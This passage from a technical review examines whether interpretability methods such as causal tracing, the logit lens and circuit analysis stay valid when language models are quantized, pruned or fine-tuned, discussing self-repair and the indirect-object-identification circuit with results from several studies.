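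There is some evidence that different tasks may depend on different weights. On humanities questions, the 2-bit model scored 48.0% when Xiao and colleagues used humanities questions to choose which weights to protect, 37.6% when they used science questions and 31.2% when they used Wikipedia text. But they also used each of these texts to calibrate GPTQ's rounding of the other weights, and the competing method showed a similar pattern. A cleaner test would calibrate every copy on the same text and change only which weights are protected. Damaging the humanities set in the original model would then show whether it gets worse at humanities questions but not science questions.

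### Why both "little change" and "much change" can be right

A quantized copy can produce the same output as the original model even if its components contribute different amounts. Suppose four heads contribute 2, 1, 1 and 0 to the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" in the original, and 1, 1, 1 and 1 in the copy. The total is 4 in both, but the strongest head's contribution has halved, and the head that contributed nothing now contributes as much as the others. Self-repair could produce such a shift. An accuracy test would not detect it, even though the ranking of heads by contribution would change substantially.

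Different tools can also give different results for the same copy. *Same Predictions, Different Reasons* (Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman, 2026) compared 8-bit image classifiers with their originals using two methods that highlight the important parts of an image. For EfficientNet-B0, which kept competitive accuracy, the copy's maps had an average correlation with the original's of 0.67 under one method and 0.23 under the other. For DenseNet161, both correlations were above 0.97, so the results depend on the model as well as the tool.

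Similarity scores can stay high even when quantization badly damages a model. In one experiment in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, rounding a single layer's residual stream multiplied perplexity by more than seven million, but CKA was still 0.916. So the high CKA that Zhou and colleagues found in their 4-bit model is weak evidence that its representations were intact.

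None of these experiments runs a full causal trace on both a model and its quantized copy, using the same facts and the same corruption. The patches by Zhou and colleagues and the Qwen3-4B patches insert full-precision values into the quantized copy. They show whether the copy can use a good state or output, but not whether its own clean state at "Tower" still restores "Paris" when the subject is corrupted.

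Comparing a model with its quantized copy requires several phrasings of each fact. When Benz and colleagues reworded the prompt for one fact in GPT-2 XL, the location found by causal tracing moved by up to eight layers. A shift of four layers between an original and its copy, measured with one prompt, could easily be variation of the same kind.

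## Pruned and fine-tuned models

Pruning removes components from a model, and fine-tuning changes what its components compute. An attention head that matters in the original model may therefore be missing from the pruned version or do something different in the fine-tuned one. To study this, researchers often use a simpler task than factual recall, one for which they already know the important heads.

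### Choosing a name instead of recalling a fact

The task is indirect object identification (IOI), the choice between two names that appeared in several earlier experiments. If the prompt is "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to", the right answer is "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, explained how GPT-2 small does this with 26 attention heads in seven classes:

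- Previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads detect that "John" appears twice.
- S-inhibition heads steer later heads away from "John", the subject.
- Name movers attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.
- Negative name movers lower the score of the name that the name movers promote.
- Backup name movers do more of the copying when the name movers fail.

Because the circuit for the indirect object identification (IOI) task is known, researchers can check what pruning did to each head. But the task tests whether a model can copy a name such as "Mary" from the prompt, not whether it can recall a fact from its weights, as it must to produce "Paris" for the Eiffel Tower prompt.

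Using an answer from the prompt and recalling a memorized one depend partly on different heads. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) gave models false statements, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball, and then asked about the same fact. Suppressing the five heads that most favored the prompt's answer made base models follow the false statement 31 to 83 percentage points less often. Suppressing the five that most favored the memorized answer changed the rate by only 4 to 25 points. Some of the most influential heads contribute to both, so IOI may still help explain how attention delivers an answer to the last position, but it is a poor substitute for studying what MLPs do at "Tower".

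### Deleting a circuit and reversing it

Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, made 12 pruned copies of GPT-2 small without retraining them. They removed 30%, 50% or 70% of either the heads or the MLP neurons, chosen at random or by size. To prune by size, they ranked all the model's heads by the size of their query weights, or all its neurons by the size of their input weights, and removed the smallest. The table shows some of the results on 300 IOI sentences, with perplexity measured on simple stories.

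| Removed | Logit difference | IOI accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.94 | 94.8% | 11.5 |
| Smallest 30% of heads | 0.20 | 51.4% | 23.4 |
| Smallest 50% of heads | −0.20 | 45.7% | 41.2 |
| Random 30% of heads | −0.71 | 36.4% | 140.1 |
| Smallest 30% of neurons | −2.48 | 17.7% | 74.6 |
| Random 30% of neurons | −0.90 | 35.6% | 102.1 |
| Smallest 70% of neurons | −0.69 | 42.2% | 18,934 |

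Removing the smallest half of the heads deleted the end of the circuit, so all three kinds of name mover contributed exactly zero to the logit difference. Faumi and Sumanathilaka credit the remaining 45.7% accuracy to other components that happen to favor the right name, but guessing between the two names would be slightly more accurate.

Removing the smallest 30% of neurons left all 26 heads in place, yet the copy preferred "John" more than 80% of the time. The heads' direct contributions to the logit difference had changed as follows. (The last two values for the pruned copy follow from percentages in the paper.)

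| Heads | Original | Pruned copy |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | +3.58 | −1.10 |
| Backup name movers | +0.43 | −0.51 |
| Negative name movers | −2.09 | +0.48 |
| S-inhibition heads | +0.38 | +0.08 |

The name mover heads still copied names, but they attended to the wrong tokens. One head gave "John" an attention weight of 0.65 and "Mary" 0.05.

Faumi and Sumanathilaka count the reversed sign of the negative name movers as part of the failure. However, these heads seem to be working as usual. They suppress whichever name the model is about to predict, which in the pruned copy is "John", and suppressing "John" favors "Mary".

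The pruned model's contributions in the table add up to −1.05, less than half of the total of −2.48. If the three early classes still contribute almost nothing directly, as in the original model, most of the preference for "John" comes from outside the known circuit.

Faumi and Sumanathilaka attribute the reversal to "context poisoning", in which the name movers attend to the wrong name because the missing neurons no longer supply information about names and positions. They say that the largest neurons carry this information and that pruning by size removes them, but the method they describe removes the smallest neurons.

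If the description of the method is right, it is unclear why removing small neurons did more harm on this task than removing random ones. One possible reason is that the researchers ranked neurons by size across the whole model but removed random neurons equally from every layer. If small neurons are concentrated in a few layers, pruning by size could remove nearly all the neurons in those layers. Results from a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model give some support to this. Its error on the pruned copy's states rose from 0.44 to 156 at layer 1 but did not rise at layer 6. Counting the removed neurons in each layer would test the explanation directly.

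### What perplexity and the tools missed

The copy with the reversed name movers is less damaged by perplexity than the copy that lost 30% of its heads at random (74.6 against 140.1), but it is much worse on IOI. This shows that perplexity is a poor guide to a particular ability, although it would hardly have led anyone to approve either copy, since both values are more than six times the original's. A direct test of IOI accuracy would also have revealed the problem, because 17.7% is far below chance.

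More pruning can also make the IOI result look better. With 70% of the neurons removed, accuracy rose to 42.2% while perplexity reached 18,934. The logit difference had moved toward zero because the model was losing its ability to distinguish the names, not recovering it.

The logit lens detected the damage late. Faumi and Sumanathilaka compared how often the lens correctly predicted the next word of a story in each copy and in the original. In eight of the 12 copies the first clear difference was at layer 6, and in none was it earlier, even though the copy with the reversed name movers had very abnormal states at layer 1. They counted a difference as clear only if accuracy fell by more than five percentage points. The lens rarely predicts the next word correctly in early layers, so its accuracy there may have been too low to fall that far.

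Activation patching became less sensitive as the damage increased. When neurons were pruned by size, the standardized difference between the heads' patching effects in the pruned copy and the original fell from 0.135 at 30% pruning to 0.059 at 70%. Faumi and Sumanathilaka warn against interpreting the smaller difference as less damage.

They repeated the experiment on a task that depends mainly on MLPs, completing sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Accuracy was 94.0% in the original model, 66.1% without the smallest 30% of heads and 0.2% without the smallest 30% of neurons. Factual recall also relies heavily on MLPs, so this task may be a better guide than IOI to how neuron pruning affects it. Faumi and Sumanathilaka list factual recall among the abilities that still need testing.

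The study covers only GPT-2 small, each random condition appears to use a single random draw, and retraining after pruning might repair some of the damage. But a larger model shows a similar mismatch between perplexity and a specific ability. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, trained an on-off switch for each of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 heads and removed the 729 that the model did not need on Wikipedia text. Perplexity on other text from the same dataset improved from 10.08 to 9.16, but the number of training passages that the model could continue word for word from their first 32 tokens fell from 5,540 to 473.

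A model fails that test if it gets a single token wrong, so it may still have most of the information. The test passages are also memorized text rather than facts such as the Eiffel Tower's location. But Meng and colleagues traced facts in GPT-2 XL, and removing 61% of its attention heads would make their attention maps hard to apply to the pruned model, regardless of its perplexity.

### Self-repair in factual recall

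Removing a component, whether by pruning or in an experiment, can change a model's output less than the component's own contribution would suggest. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured this effect, called self-repair, in *The Hydra Effect*, using 1,209 factual prompts and a 32-layer language model with 7 billion parameters. They replaced the output of one layer at a time, at the last token position, with that layer's output from other prompts.

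They expected each replacement to lower the answer's logit by at least as much as the layer normally added directly, since it could also disrupt later layers. For most layers and prompts, the logit fell by less. When an attention layer was replaced, a later attention layer often contributed more. Late MLPs, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes made up for about 70% of the lost logits. Heimersheim and Nanda cite this figure in their warning about self-repair.

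One suggested cause of self-repair was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout is not a necessary cause. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found self-repair for individual attention heads on ordinary text too, but described it as imperfect and noisy.

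*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that the opposition seen in "self-repair" already exists in the undamaged model, although the term suggests a reaction to damage. Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit of "Paris", and a later neuron subtracts half of whatever the head adds. Together they contribute 2 − 1 = 1. Without the head, the neuron has nothing to subtract from, so the logit falls by 1 instead of 2, even though the neuron follows the same rule in both cases.

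Ahmad and colleagues had four models judge whether factual statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers varied the strength of these neurons' signal and measured the response of later components. For 68 of the 81 components that the signal could reach, the response rose or fell reliably with the signal's strength, and 52 of those 68 worked against the signal. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the responses at two others with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91.

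The proportion of opposing components may not be typical, because Ahmad and colleagues selected components whose weights promote or suppress words for "true" or "false". Constant opposition also may not explain every case of self-repair. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) attributed 39% of GPT-2 small's self-repair on IOI to two negative heads and found that backup heads use a different mechanism.

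Removing a component therefore correctly measures how much the output depends on it, but underestimates its contribution in the intact model. Restoring it in a causal trace can also underestimate that contribution. In the example, restoring the head makes the neuron subtract again, so the trace measures an effect of 1. Direct logit attribution gives the full 2, but omits the head's effects through later components.

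### Accounting for the missing damage

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, use both kinds of measurement to calculate how much a model repairs. They damage the heads that retrieve the right name in IOI and write

H = D − R − B − N

- H (harm) is the fall in the model's logit difference.
- D (deficit) is the direct contribution that the damaged heads have lost.
- R (release) is the amount by which copy-suppression heads, such as the negative name movers, now subtract less.
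- B (backup) is the net change in the direct contributions of all other heads and MLPs.
- N (normalization) is the remaining change, which comes from the final normalization.

The equation holds by definition, because N is whatever the other terms leave out. It separates the damage from the response to that damage, but doesn't explain why the response occurs.

In Pythia-410M, Gupta and colleagues rounded the weights of ten retrieval heads to 4 bits, deliberately using a badly fitting rounding grid to produce large errors. The heads lost 1.70 logits of direct contribution, but the output lost only 0.54, so the rest of the model made up for 68% of the loss. Gupta and colleagues left all the other components at full precision, so an ordinary 4-bit copy might make up for less of the loss.

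To compare model sizes, they removed retrieval heads from six Pythia models, all trained on the same data in the same order. They then estimated how much each model would recover from a deficit of 0.5 logits. The 410-million-parameter model would recover about 0.55 logits, slightly more than it had lost, while the 12-billion-parameter model would remain 0.38 below its original logit difference.

A second experiment, with 2,000 new prompts and deficits of about 0.8, shows where the repair came from. The values are in logits.

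| Pythia model | Deficit (D) | Release (R) | Backup (B) | Normalization (N) | Harm (H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.02 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The retrieval heads in the three smallest models would seem useless or even harmful if judged by the effect of removing them. In the 12B model, the same test would capture about two thirds of their contribution.

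Repair drops sharply between the 1.4B and 2.8B models. The three smallest models repair everything, while the three largest repair less than half. Among the small models, less suppression explains most of the repair in the 410M model but almost none in the 1B and 1.4B models.

Self-repair also remains important in the largest model. When Gupta and colleagues prevented 34 of the 12B model's backup heads from changing their output, harm rose from 0.58 to 0.88. The small net figure for backup may understate the effect of these heads, because other components change in the opposite direction.

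### Do larger models suffer more from compression?

The paper's experiments support the claim that larger Pythia models repair less of an equal loss. This is narrower than what the title and subtitle, *Why Compression Hurts More as Language Models Scale*, suggest, which is that larger models suffer more from compression. Larger models may also lose less when compressed. With a better rounding grid, 4-bit quantization of the retrieval heads produced a deficit of less than 0.5 logits in the 1.4B and 2.8B models. Zhou and colleagues also found that larger Qwen3 models kept more of their benchmark performance at 4 bits than smaller ones did.

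Size alone doesn't predict how much a model repairs. McGrath and colleagues found about 70% repair on facts in a 7B model, while Pythia-6.9B repaired only 32% of the loss on IOI. The two experiments differ in model, task and the parts removed, and any of these differences could explain the gap.

Self-repair complicates comparisons between an original model and its compressed copy. Suppose a head directly contributes 1.0 logit in both models. When the head is removed, other heads make up 70% of the loss in the original but only 20% in the copy, because the copy's backup heads are damaged. Removing the head therefore costs 0.3 logits in the original and 0.8 in the copy. The head seems almost three times as important in the copy, although its direct contribution is the same. Reporting the direct contribution alongside the effect of removal would show this.

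Suppression may also affect lens curves. In the four smaller Pythia models, the right name's lead over the wrong one under the logit lens rose above its final value and then fell. In the two largest models, it peaked at the last layer. Gupta and colleagues suggest that small models favor the answer too strongly at first and rely on suppression to correct this. But the fall disappeared when they compared the right name with the average of all other tokens instead of with the wrong name. A late drop in a lens curve is therefore weak evidence of suppression unless it appears with more than one measure.

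### Reusing a lens after fine-tuning

A tuned lens learns the format of one model's hidden states, which fine-tuning could change. Belrose and colleagues tested this on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA 13B. They combined the trained maps from a LLaMA lens with Vicuna's unembedding, then compared the result with a lens trained on Vicuna.

On conversations, the two lenses matched Vicuna's final output about equally well. On general text, the KL divergence of the transferred lens was higher by at most 0.3 bits per byte, or 1.2 bits for a four-byte token, which would be a noticeable error. The transferred lens still did much better than the logit lens.

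This suggests that fine-tuning left the format of the hidden states mostly unchanged. However, the comparison averages over all kinds of tokens, so the transferred lens could still give wrong readings for the few facts that fine-tuning altered. A newly fitted lens is safer for studying those facts. Belrose and colleagues also suggest using a lens to monitor how representations change during fine-tuning. For that purpose the lens should stay fixed, because refitting would adapt it to the changes.

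### Whether fine-tuned models use the same heads

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied a task called entity tracking. The prompt lists the contents of seven boxes, as in "The apple is in Box F", and ends with "Box F contains the". They found 72 attention heads in LLaMA 7B that could do the task as well as the whole model when every other head's output was replaced with its average. They then tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model.

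| Model | Fine-tuning data | Accuracy, all heads | Accuracy, same 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | none | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna 7B | conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat 7B | arithmetic, small added matrices | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat 7B | arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

Random sets of 72 heads scored close to zero. The original circuit therefore explains most of each fine-tuned model's performance, and its heads kept their roles. They track the position of the correct object in the list, then retrieve the object at that position.

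Studying only Goat, however, would give a misleading picture of LLaMA's circuit. When Prakash and colleagues searched for the circuits of Goat and FLoat from scratch, each circuit contained 175 heads, including nearly all of the 72 in LLaMA's, so over half of the heads in each were not part of LLaMA's circuit.

Prakash and colleagues also copied head outputs from the fine-tuned models into LLaMA. The outputs of the heads that fetch the object raised LLaMA's accuracy to the fine-tuned models' level, so LLaMA could use the improved signal. The researchers caution that they studied only one task and three fine-tuned models. The task's answer is in the prompt, as in IOI.

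Du, Li and colleagues (2025) come closer to studying stored facts in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*. They had base and fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B judge paired statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France", as true or false. They then copied single hidden states from the run on the true statement into the run on the false one and measured how far the model's answer shifted toward "TRUE".

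In the Llama models, the maps for the base and fine-tuned versions had correlations between 0.979 and 0.998. Du and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning does not change where models store knowledge. But the maps show only which states the models use to judge a statement that already contains the answer. The correlations may also be too high, because Du and colleagues first set every value in the lower half of each map's range to zero. Single cells still differed by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The broad pattern survived fine-tuning, but a claim about one layer and token needs checking in both models.

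When they patched between models, states from the base model almost always worked in the fine-tuned one, but states from the fine-tuned model often failed in the base one. They infer that fine-tuning keeps the old representations usable and adds new ones. Prakash and colleagues, however, successfully copied outputs from a fine-tuned model into LLaMA, perhaps because they copied the outputs of a few selected heads instead of whole hidden states.

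### Similar circuits can give different answers

Pandere and colleagues found that models can behave very differently even when they use nearly the same heads. They compared base and instruction-tuned versions of a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model on prompts containing one short sentence that contradicted a known fact. The base models followed the false sentence 65% to 87% of the time, and the tuned models only 22% to 37%. Yet eight or nine of the ten most important heads were the same in both versions. The connections between components overlapped less, with 28 to 38 of the top 50 in common.

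Pandere and colleagues expect that tools developed on base models will therefore work on their instruction-tuned versions. That seems reasonable for choosing which heads to examine, but the strength of those heads can differ between the two models. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports that instruction tuning in Llama-3.1-8B barely changed the heads that retrieve an answer but strengthened early heads that carry an opinion stated in the prompt. The ten strongest of these early heads in the tuned model had an average effect of 0.116, up from 0.051 in the base model. This comparison exaggerates the increase because the heads were chosen for their strength in the tuned model. Across the early heads as a group, the fitted slope was 1.33, which suggests that their effects grew by about a third.

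*Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) also found that mathematical fine-tuning changed connections more than components, by a factor of two to three on three tasks. If the same states still mattered after fine-tuning, a trace that restores one state at a time would miss this change, so finding it requires patching the connections themselves.

How much of a circuit survives may also depend on the training method. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) compares supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers, with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, for adapting Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to science questions. Supervised fine-tuning taught the new task faster but disrupted existing circuits more and caused more forgetting. An auditor should therefore find out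 how the developers trained a fine-tuned copy before relying on a trace of the base model.
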